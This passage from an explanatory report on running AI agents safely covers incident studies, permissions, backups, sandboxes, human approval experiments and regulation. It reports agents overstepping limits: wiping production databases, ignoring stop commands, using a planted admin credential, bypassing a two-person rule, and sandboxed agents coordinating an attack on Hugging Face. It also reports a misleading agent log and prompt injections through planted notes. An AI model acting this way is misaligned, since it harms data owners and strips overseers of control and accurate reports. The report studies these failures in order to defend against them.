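The records are more useful for finding gaps in tests. All 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a security benchmark, involve an attacker, so it cannot reproduce any of the registry's 92 safety failures that occurred without an attacker. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, which could have influenced what they collected and how they classified it.

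### Rebuilding incidents

Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 reported incidents as 108 offline tests, which can measure how often an agent fails in a given situation. Nearly all the tests have a matched control meant to remove only the hazard reported as the cause. In their version of the Replit incident, the application's test suite recreates a table in a database shared with the live site, so an agent that runs the suite to check its work wipes the production records. In the control, the suite uses a temporary database.

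The researchers ran five models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Sol). Depending on the model, the reported harm occurred in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. In the Replit test, models wiped the records in about half of the runs with the hazard and in none of the 15 control runs. These rates apply to situations built around a known hazard, and the researchers had to reconstruct details that the reports left out. Differences between the tests explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained 2%.

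Of 72 incidents that caused real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. In 23 of the 72, the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database. In 21, it took a high-impact step without the confirmation, limit or narrower scope that a human process would require.

Repeating the rules to the agent did little to prevent harm. On tests that each model had often failed, harm occurred in 85% to 98% of runs, and restating the rule in the user's message lowered this only to 67% to 80%. A warning after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence worked better, reducing harm to one run in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% of runs for the other models. However, someone can write such a warning only if they already know about the hazard.

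The team also tested defences taken from incident reports and vendors' fixes, and adapted some tests to get around those defences. The table gives total results across all five models.

| Defence | Runs with harm | Runs with harm after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tool calls | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 (0%) | 3 of 62 (5%) |

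The team tested these defences on different incidents, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The middle row also combines narrow credentials and spending caps with lists of allowed or forbidden actions, without separate results for each. The adapted versions succeeded mainly against checks that matched the form of an action. In one case, a rule covered certain web paths, and the adapted version put the same data at an unlisted path.

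### Narrow and short-lived permissions

A permission limit works even if the agent doesn't recognise a hazard. The agent that cleans late-payment data, for example, needs to read invoices and propose corrections, but it doesn't need to drop tables or access the backups. If it works in staging, its account should have no rights in production. That restriction would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, provided that the agent could not find a broader credential.

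A saved sign-in can give an agent more authority than anyone intended. Wang and colleagues recreated an incident in which an OpenAI agent entered Australian government health portals. The five models they tested used a browser's saved sign-in to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 runs.

Permissions can also expire. A system might give a repair agent write access to one table for 30 minutes, after which a credential left in a log or file no longer works. Expiry does not prevent mistakes during those 30 minutes, so the permission still has to be narrow.

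Approval of a tool should likewise apply only to the version that someone reviewed. In one test, a tool changed after it was approved. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 runs when approval was tied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it was tied to a digital fingerprint of the tool's description, checked at every call.

### Spending caps

A spending cap has to act before the money is gone. A report on yesterday's costs cannot do this, and neither can an alert that nobody reads overnight. The program that passes requests to the model can apply a simple rule:

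Allow the next call only if S + R + m ≤ B

Here S is the amount spent, R is the amount reserved for calls still running, m is the most the next call could cost, and B is the budget. With a budget of $500, $470 spent, $20 reserved for running calls and a next call that could cost up to $15, the total could reach $505, so the program refuses the call.

Agents that work on the same task must share one budget, because ten agents with separate $500 caps can spend $5,000. A cap can also stop an agent halfway through a repair, so the company should reserve enough money to finish or undo the change.

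### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent can run code without reaching other systems. It contains mistakes only if nothing inside it gives the agent access to those systems.

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes to test their hacking skills. It intended the sandboxes to be isolated, but they shared an internal package repository. According to an investigation by the evaluation group METR, some agents with impossible tasks discovered one another through the repository, and one of them opened a message board. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported that agents had reached internal datasets and service credentials.

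Wang and colleagues recreated the first step with 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents on an offline network. Half of the agents lacked a key they needed for their task. When a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of these 35 agents posted requests for their keys. When the same line listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running.

In another run, 39 of the 50 agents without a key messaged other workers despite instructions not to. That run also included a sentence about scoring, absent from the original reports, that may have encouraged them. The researchers recommend removing shared services from sandboxes.

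### How much permissions and backups help

In a study published in November 2026, Kaya and colleagues measure how permissions and recovery features affect damage to a database. They develop a database tool called LibreDB Studio.

#### What the study varied and measured

In the first part, a script made 22 kinds of mistake in four database systems, with no model involved. The mistakes included dropping a table, deleting rows without a filter and running a staging clean-up in production. The researchers compared five levels of protection:

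- the default account, which usually has full rights
- a least-privilege account, which can read and change rows but not drop tables
- a simple denylist, a filter that rejects commands matching dangerous patterns
- a stronger denylist
- the least-privilege account combined with the stronger denylist

They repeated the mistakes with and without the minimum backup that each vendor's documentation describes.

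In the second part, agents worked on nine database systems in 9,468 trials. The main tests used four small open-weight models (8 to 12 billion parameters): Qwen3.5-9B, Granite-4.1-8B, Ministral-3-8B and Gemma-4-12B. The agents received ordinary requests, such as freeing disk space or summarising support notes, with no warning about hazards such as a support note that told AI assistants to delete every cancelled order. This part compared the default and least-privilege accounts, without prepared backups.

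The researchers marked every fiftieth record as protected. After each trial, a program compared the database with its original state, without using the agent's report of what it had done. A trial counted as a permanent loss if a protected record was still missing or wrongly changed after an attempt to recover it with the database's built-in features.

#### Results without a model

Backups made the clearest difference. Without one, 17 of 21 mistakes caused permanent loss in PostgreSQL, 18 of 21 in both MySQL and MariaDB, and 15 of 17 in SQLite. With the minimum backup, no mistake caused permanent loss in any of the four databases.

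This was an easy test of the backups because the researchers made each one just before a mistake, with no legitimate changes in between. In a live system, restoring last night's copy would lose today's work unless the database also keeps a log of changes to replay. In MySQL and MariaDB, restoring the data did not remove an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created.

The next table compares the least-privilege account with the stronger denylist. Each case is one mistake in one database system.

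| Kind of mistake | Cases | Prevented by least privilege | Prevented by the denylist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping tables or databases | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting many rows | 12 | 25% | 50% |
| Changing many rows | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Changing the table structure | 9 | 100% | 67% |
| Cleaning up production instead of staging | 3 | 0% | 0% |

The same people wrote the denylist and the mistakes in the same week, so the denylist would probably do worse against unfamiliar mistakes. It also stopped none of the three commands written to get past it.

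Neither defence stopped the clean-up in production, because the account had permission to delete rows there. Limiting the account to staging should prevent that mistake.

#### Results with agents

Each percentage in the table comes from 431 or 432 trials. The two right-hand columns leave out trials in which the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table, stored beside the original.

| Database | Any loss, default account | Any loss, least privilege | Original data lost, default account | Original data lost, least privilege |
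|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | Not applicable | 6.3% | Not applicable |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0.0% |

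Least privilege reduced total losses in most of the systems. But in PostgreSQL, MySQL and OpenSearch, it mainly stopped agents from dropping the backup copy and hardly changed how often they lost original data. The restricted account could still delete rows. Between a third and just over half of the original-data losses in these three systems and ClickHouse came from agents that followed the planted support note.

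In the disk-space task, when the database blocked agents from emptying or dropping a table, some got the same result by deleting its rows. They did this in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

In Valkey and Kafka, the restricted account lacked the commands that had caused most of the losses, and losses of original data fell to zero. The Valkey result partly reflects the test's layout, which put production data in the database that every connection opens first. Agents that failed to switch to staging therefore erased the production data.

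Agents could also get around the restrictions by using an administrator credential that the researchers had left in the data. The credential appeared in an agent's results in 106 of 4,032 restricted trials. The agent used it in 24 of those 106, usually to make a change that the task required but its own account could not make.

Least privilege lowered success on routine tasks by at most nine percentage points, although in Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey the models did too poorly on these tasks for the study to detect a drop.

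In at least 20% of the trials where an agent caused damage, it gave no usable account of that damage, mostly because it ran out of turns before reporting. Kaya and colleagues recommend comparing the database before and after to find out what to restore.

#### How far the results apply

The study did not test the leading commercial models, which might make fewer mistakes. Among the models it tested, larger ones were no safer. On a smaller set of trials, permanent loss was 12.0% for the Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, 10.8% for the one with 9 billion and 12.7% for the one with 35 billion.

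The percentages are also less precise than 432 independent trials would make them, because each database had only 36 distinct task wordings and repeated runs usually ended the same way. With this taken into account, the interval for MySQL's 15.3% is 7.2% to 25.0%. Under the default account, losses varied about as much across models (3.0% to 16.8%) as across databases, so the study doesn't establish that the choice of database matters more than the choice of model.

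### Delayed deletion and separate backups

Agents destroyed protected data in 14.4% of the Cassandra trials with the default account, but recovery restored all of it because Cassandra takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for 480 seconds by default, and recovery reduced its losses from 15.7% to 3.9%.

The researchers attempted recovery within seconds, so their results may overstate how well these features work in practice. A 480-second delay doesn't help if an agent drops a table at 2 a.m. and an engineer notices at 8 a.m. Railway's delayed deletion has the same weakness if the delay is too short. The agent must also be unable to skip the delay, which is possible in ClickHouse with a command that requests immediate deletion.

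Delayed deletion rarely helps with silent errors, such as a data-cleaning agent's wrong corrections. A company needs to keep backups for longer than such errors are likely to remain hidden.

Backups failed for different reasons in these incidents. PocketOS kept its backups on the volume that the agent deleted. DataTalks.Club's automated snapshots disappeared with the database. In the Swedish case, the backup did not work. To be useful, a backup needs to be in a separate account that the agent cannot change, and someone needs to test regularly that it can be restored.

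In the agent trials, 215 of the 392 losses under default accounts affected only the backup copy beside the original. In 154 of these, the agent had followed an instruction to remove everything not on a list, and the list left out the backup. A person could make the same mistake, because a copy stored among the working tables looks like clutter.

### Working on a separate branch of the data

A data branch keeps unfinished work away from the tables everyone uses, whereas backups repair damage after it happens. *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (November 2025) describes this design in Bauplan, a commercial lakehouse. A lakehouse stores tables as files in cloud storage and lets different programs query them.

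In Bauplan, every write creates a new snapshot, and the old one remains. A branch is a named line of snapshots, like a branch of program code. Creating a branch takes few resources, even with billions of rows, because the system doesn't copy the tables and stores new data only when something changes.

Suppose an agent has rewritten the pipeline that rebuilds the payments table and then calculates each customer's average delay. A run goes through four steps:

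1. Bauplan opens a temporary branch from `main`, the version that the company's models and reports read.
2. It reads the source tables and runs each part of the pipeline in its own container, with no internet access.
3. It writes the new payments and average delays to the temporary branch.
4. If every part succeeds, it merges both tables into `main` together. If any part fails, it leaves `main` unchanged and keeps the branch open for inspection.

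Merging the tables at once prevents a mix of old and new data. If the pipeline wrote directly to `main` and crashed after the first table, the late-payment model would combine today's payments with yesterday's averages. Each table would be valid on its own, so an ordinary check might miss the problem.

For repairs, the platform adds the engineer's acceptance test before the merge, and an engineer then reviews the branch like any other code change. The right to merge should belong to a separate account, because an agent that can merge its own work can skip the review.

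The design protects data from unfinished or untested changes, but the tests still have to detect wrong results. A pipeline that reads cents as dollars can finish without errors and pass a test that checks only column names and row counts. If the merge turns out to be wrong, the old tables can be restored from the earlier snapshots.

The position paper, written mostly by Bauplan staff, reports no measurements, so it gives no evidence about how often branches prevent damage or how much work the merges create.

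### Undo and retry in live systems

A live service is harder to branch, because customers are using the system while the agent tries to repair it. Stratus, the operations agent in the SREGym tests, instead undoes a failed repair before trying another, so the new attempt doesn't start from a system that the failed one altered.

An undo-and-retry loop needs a record of the state before each change and a test of whether the change helped. For example, an agent might test whether the checkout service is slow because it has too few copies. It records that there are three, raises the number to six and measures response times. If they don't improve, it returns the number to three and investigates another cause.

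If each attempt has a 40% chance of success and the attempts are independent, three attempts succeed with probability:

1 − 0.6³ = 78%

Real attempts are rarely independent, because an agent that has misunderstood the fault may keep making similar mistakes.

The calculation also assumes that each undo is complete, which is often false. An agent can restore a setting or an earlier version of a program, but it can't recover unsaved data that a restart erased from memory. Undoing a change can also overwrite a change an engineer has made since. A cautious system would let the agent retry only actions that have a tested way to undo them, and would lock the affected settings while the agent works.

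### Actions that cannot be undone

Some actions take effect outside the company, where neither a backup nor a branch can reverse them.

A payment may be impossible to recover once the recipient has it. Wang and colleagues include the case of an agent that mistakenly transferred about $441,000 in cryptocurrency after confusing the units of a token amount. None of the five main models they tested repeated the error, but the older Llama-3.1-8B did.

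A company can't fully undo a message by correcting it, because the recipient may still remember the original. If an agent sends final payment demands to 300 customers who have already paid, an apology only limits the damage.

Disclosed data can spread beyond the company's control. In one group of incidents, coding agents published internal screenshots in public code repositories. Deleting the files does not delete copies that others have already made. The company can cancel a disclosed credential to prevent further use, but this does not undo anything already done with it.

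Limits on actions that can't be undone have to work before the agent acts. A company can cap the size and daily total of payments, allow only approved recipients, or require a person's approval. It can also hold outgoing messages for an hour so that they can be cancelled. The strongest limit for private data, such as a customer's bank details, is not to give it to the agent.

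## Human approval, monitoring and accountability

A person's approval may be the last safeguard before an agent takes an irreversible action, such as making a payment. Approval works only if the reviewer notices problems, and recent experiments suggest that reviewers often don't.

### Approving, supervising and reviewing

A person can approve each action before it happens, supervise the agent with the power to stop it, or review the work afterwards. In the earlier example, an agent emails final payment demands to 300 customers who have already paid. An approver can prevent all 300 emails, and a supervisor who notices the mistake after 40 can prevent the other 260. A reviewer who finds it the next morning can only apologise and keep the agent from doing it again.

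| Form of oversight | What the person must see | Time available | What the person can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The exact action and its target, the original request, and any earlier steps that affect the consequences | As long as the work can wait | The whole action |
| Supervising with the power to stop | Actions as they happen, and signs that something is wrong | From the first visible sign until the harm is complete | Only the actions still to come |
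| Reviewing afterwards | The result, and the state of the system before and after | Hours or days, while other people and programs may already be using the result | Whatever is reversible, and future runs |

Supervisors sometimes have no time to react. An agent deleted PocketOS's production database in about nine seconds, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. Other runs last so long that a supervisor's attention may drift. Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it stopped or its user interrupted it, but by January 2026 one run in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

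A supervisor also needs a control that ends the agent's program or cancels its access, because a typed "stop" is one more instruction for the model to interpret. Wang and colleagues describe a director at Meta who watched an agent delete emails from her inbox and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, without effect. It had deleted more than 200 by the time she reached her computer and ended the program.

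### What an approver needs to see

A request can look harmless on its own and still break the user's instructions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals of some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains more than the totals.

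An experiment with 80 volunteers tested how much the display matters. Each volunteer saw one of four displays and judged 12 requests, six of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action and its details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
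| The same, plus the user's instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, and it disappeared when a violation depended on a chain of steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two fuller displays.

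Approvers at work may well do worse than these figures suggest. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which would make most people suspicious, while a real approver may see hundreds of harmless requests before a dangerous one.

### Why approval weakens as volume grows

Suppose a company's agents make 400 requests a day and a proper check takes two minutes:

400 × 2 minutes = 800 minutes = 13 hours 20 minutes

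One person cannot do this in a working day. Eight hours without a break would allow 72 seconds per request. At 16.3 seconds each, the median for the shortest display in the experiment, the day's requests would take about 1 hour 50 minutes. But at that pace, and with that little information, people approved more than half of the unsafe requests.

Records of actual use show that people refuse very few requests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% reported in its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably safe.

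The August article reports a more direct experiment, in which a research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Someone who gets 400 requests a day would reach 50 an eighth of the way through the day.

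Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had a commercial interest in them. The testers also worked in a test environment, and engineers protecting their own production database would probably be more careful, though it's unclear by how much.

People also hand over more control as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to supervising. That is plausible, but many interruptions had little to do with safety. In 17%, for example, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who no longer approve each action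 also have more reason to interrupt, since they can't simply refuse a request.

Practitioners' own accounts are only a little more reassuring. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

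*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

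### Whether reviewers find errors in finished work

Reviewing afterwards gives people more time, but they still miss many errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions.

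Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks (39%). When they missed it, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went into fixing it. Skill in Python was associated with better results, but experience with AI agents was not.

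A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 defects when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Passing tests can also give reviewers false assurance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, and that an agent's plan accurately described what it would do. An agent's log can also mislead reviewers. In one of three small studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a participant ordering food read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart, but the cart contained two. Reviewers therefore need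 to see the actual state of the system as well as the agent's account of it.

Better displays may not solve this. In the last of the three studies, a redesigned display helped 12 participants find errors faster, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but faster reviews aren't evidence that the reviews are better.

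### Limiting approval to irreversible or unusual actions

One response to approval fatigue is to ask people to approve only irreversible or unusual actions, which would greatly reduce the number of requests. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of about a million agent actions looked irreversible. At that rate, 400 requests would include about three irreversible ones, which a person could check properly in six minutes. The 0.8% figure is rough because a Claude model judged each action without seeing the ones around it, and nearly half of the actions came from software engineering.

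In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they check risky requests (those to write, delete or gain extra privileges) more closely. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them but only 3% of individual permission requests. However, users may reject a plan because they want something done differently, so the higher rate doesn't show that they are better at spotting danger when they review plans.

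#### A test with fewer prompts

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of asking for approval. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested.

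One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight routine actions and referred the other ten to the group, including all seven that overreached. A third group set a rule in advance for each of four kinds of action: "allow", "ask" or "never".

| Method | Average number of prompts | Overreaching actions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 18.0 | 40% |
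| A model decides when to ask | 10.0 | 46% |
| The user sets standing rules | 10.9 | 60% |

Fewer prompts did not lead to more careful decisions. The difference between the first two groups may be due to chance, but it does not suggest that people became stricter when most prompts concerned real overreach. The standing rules did worst because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually approved the action when asked. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

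The experiment is inconclusive, partly because eighteen actions are too few to cause much fatigue, so reducing the number of prompts had little chance to help. Participants may also have been happy with some of the extra actions. For example, most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Still, the result suggests that a company should improve what each request shows as well as reduce the number of requests.

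#### Who decides what counts as unusual

Limited approval also depends on selecting the right requests for review. A rule that requires approval only for unfamiliar recipients would let the agent send the full invoice rows to the auditor, because the auditor is an approved recipient. To catch this, a program would have to track where the file's contents came from. Hossain and colleagues built one that detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of attacks in which one agent completed the unsafe action fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

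Anthropic's automated check uses a second model to decide which actions to block. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. The testers refused only six commands that it had allowed, so adding human approval would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

The check did less well on real mistakes. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which an agent tried to go further than its user wanted, and an earlier version of the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses, the check correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as permitted by the user. It also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, which would mean one or two false alarms among 400 requests.

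Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice is reasonable, but Anthropic's own experiment shows that hurried approvals add little. The evidence best supports leaving routine requests to automated checks and having a person review a few important ones, with the consequences explained and enough time to examine them. None of these studies tested that combination over weeks of ordinary work.

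An agent's need for approval may also change over time. Biswas and colleagues propose that an agent could ask a supervisor for more freedom in a particular kind of case and gain it permanently after repeated success. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect supervisor fatigue, so a company should count checked outcomes rather than approvals.

### How oversight fails: 695 incidents

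In their November 2026 taxonomy, Wang and colleagues sorted 695 publicly reported incidents by what went wrong between people and AI systems. They define "agent" broadly, so the incidents involve chatbots, voice assistants and a self-driving feature as well as agents that a company might use to repair a pipeline. They classed 453 incidents as low autonomy, where a person was involved in each step, and 242 as high autonomy, where the system acted on its own between points of human involvement.

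The taxonomy has 12 kinds of failure in three stages, and an incident can involve more than one kind. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

| Stage | Failure | Incidents | Share of low-autonomy incidents | Share of high-autonomy incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the interaction | Unclear role of the agent | 88 | 14% | 10% |
| | Unclear source of information | 224 | 41% | 17% |
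| | Limited view of what the agent is doing | 38 | 4% | 8% |
| | Too little control | 81 | 10% | 15% |
| | Agent goes beyond the request | 261 | 38% | 38% |
| When something goes wrong | Nobody notices the failure | 152 | 25% | 16% |
| | No time to intervene | 60 | 1% | 22% |
| | Attempt to stop or take over fails | 42 | 6% | 7% |
| | No effective repair | 42 | 5% | 8% |
| Over time | Behaviour drifts | 56 | 9% | 5% |
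| | Authority extends beyond its original purpose | 44 | 4% | 12% |
| | Unhealthy dependence | 54 | 11% | 2% |

People had no meaningful chance to stop the harm in 22% of high-autonomy incidents, compared with 1% of low-autonomy ones. This was the largest increase from low to high autonomy. AI systems went beyond the request equally often in both groups, so closer human involvement doesn't seem to prevent that failure, at least among reported cases.

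Wang and colleagues warn against treating the counts as failure rates. The incidents come from news reports and public databases, which over-represent severe and consumer-facing cases and rarely include failures that companies caught internally. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly more recent, so some of the differences may reflect newer products.

An approval step may not help if the agent skips it, if it doesn't cover the action that matters, if the agent inherits the authority of the person who was supposed to approve, or if that person approves out of habit.

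### Identity, records and responsibility

An incident at Amazon in December 2025 illustrates the inherited-authority problem. According to Wang and colleagues, an engineer assigned Amazon's Kiro coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent inherited the engineer's elevated access. This let it bypass a rule that two people must sign off on production changes. The agent deleted and recreated the environment, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland China was offline for about 13 hours.

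Giving each agent its own account makes this less likely, because the company can then give the agent fewer rights than the engineer and refuse to count it as a person in a two-person rule. Separate accounts also make it possible to trace a change to the agent that made it. If the cleaning agent and the repair agent both write to the payments table through one shared account, the log shows that a value changed but not which agent changed it.

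The record should also show who assigned the task, because one agent can delegate work to another. Anthropic notes that the second agent receives the first agent's instruction as if it came from the user, so even an unauthorised task looks legitimate. Its system therefore checks the task at delegation, when it can still compare the task with the user's original request.

#### Reconstructing a decision

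An investigator should be able to find out why an agent acted as it did. The original prompt is not enough to explain this, because the agent may have learned from later cases and may give a different answer when run again.

For a decision to clip payment amounts at 10,000, the company would need to have saved at least:

- the agent's identity, the model version and its instructions at the time
- the data and past incidents that it read
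- the exact command it ran and the values before and after
- the rule or person that allowed the command, and what that person saw

The last item matters when something goes wrong. An approver who saw only "Clean the payments table?" had little chance of catching the mistake, while one who saw a sample of the changed amounts might have caught it. The record should come from the software that carries out the actions, because the agent's own description may be incomplete or wrong.

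After an incident, the company should also record how many actions the agent had taken since a person was last involved, whether an approval step existed, whether anyone could undo the result, and who was harmed. Wang and colleagues found that neither of the two public databases they used records these facts.

#### Who is at fault

Even complete records may not settle who is responsible when several agents contributed to a failure. In the earlier example of payments that switched from dollars to cents, either the monitoring agent or the cleaning agent could have prevented the harm by responding correctly, yet each may have followed its instructions.

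The records can show where the wrong values entered the system, but the company has to decide beforehand who should check that the payments make sense. Each agent needs a named owner who can change its instructions and switch it off. Someone also needs to be responsible for the late-payment predictions as a whole, because they can be wrong even when each agent has done its job.

Wang and colleagues argue that when people could not see, stop or undo an agent's failure, part of the responsibility belongs to whoever configured the agent that way. By this reasoning, a manager who gives one person 400 requests a day to review should share the blame for the bad ones that get through.

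### Rules in the European Union and Singapore

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires record-keeping and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. The classification depends mainly on what a system is for, not on whether it contains an agent. For example, assessing individuals' creditworthiness is a high-risk use, but predicting which companies will pay invoices late probably is not.

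Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also stay aware of automation bias, which Singapore's digital ministry describes in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* as over-trusting an automated system because it has been reliable in the past. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each action.

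These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Singapore's guidance deals with agents directly, but it is voluntary. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published version 1.5 in May 2026 and updated it in June. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) separates what an agent is able to do from how freely it can decide what to do. It then describes four levels of human involvement:

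- The agent proposes each action, and a person reviews and approves it.
- The agent and a person work together, with approval at significant steps such as writing to a database.
- The agent works alone and needs approval only at critical steps or after failures, such as before deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount.
- The agent works without approval, and a person observes or audits its actions afterwards.

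IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent is impractical at scale. It recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, managed identities and access controls for agents, and a clear division of responsibility within the company and with its suppliers.

It also tells companies to audit their oversight, for instance by tracking how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. These measures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. A 3% refusal rate could mean that people approve requests without reading them, or that the other 97% were fine. Very short response times are a clearer warning, because nobody can check a complicated database change in three seconds.

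A company can test its reviewers by planting harmless requests that a careful person would refuse, counting how many get through, and showing the reviewers the results. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed before they began the second half. They then caught 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%, although practice with the tasks may explain some of the improvement.

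## How companies run agents in production

Most agents companies run have less freedom than the designs and benchmarks above would allow. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. The study was first posted in December 2025 and presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

### Twenty interviews and a survey

The researchers interviewed the teams behind 20 agent systems, 14 in full production and six in a final pilot phase. Each interview lasted 30 to 90 minutes and covered how the system worked, how the team tested it and what limited its use.

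They also surveyed people who build agents. They received 306 valid responses, but the main results use only the 86 about systems in production or pilot. Every question was optional, so the percentages are often based on far fewer than 86 answers.

| Finding | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The system follows a workflow that people defined in advance | 80% | 20 interview cases |
| The team has no set of test tasks with known answers | 75% | 20 interview cases |
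| The team uses models as supplied, without further training | 70% | 20 interview cases |
| The agent runs at most about ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey responses |
| People check whether the output is correct | 74% | 31 survey responses |
| Another language model judges the output | 52% | 31 survey responses |
| The agent may take minutes or longer to respond | 66% | 53 survey responses |
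| The agent mainly serves other software | 8% | 67 survey responses |

The 80% figure is 16 of the 20 cases. In one of them, an insurance claims agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It can choose how to do each task but not the order. The repair loop has a similar mix of fixed stages and freedom within them.

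Teams said they restricted their agents to keep them controllable. A step limit also reduces how much can go wrong before a person checks the work.

People check agents' work both during development and after release. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge combined it with human review. Some sent experts the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Without the random sample, a team would not learn how often the judge is confident but wrong. The 74% figure describes how teams check their agents but doesn't measure how well those checks work, and reviewers in the approval experiments missed many errors.

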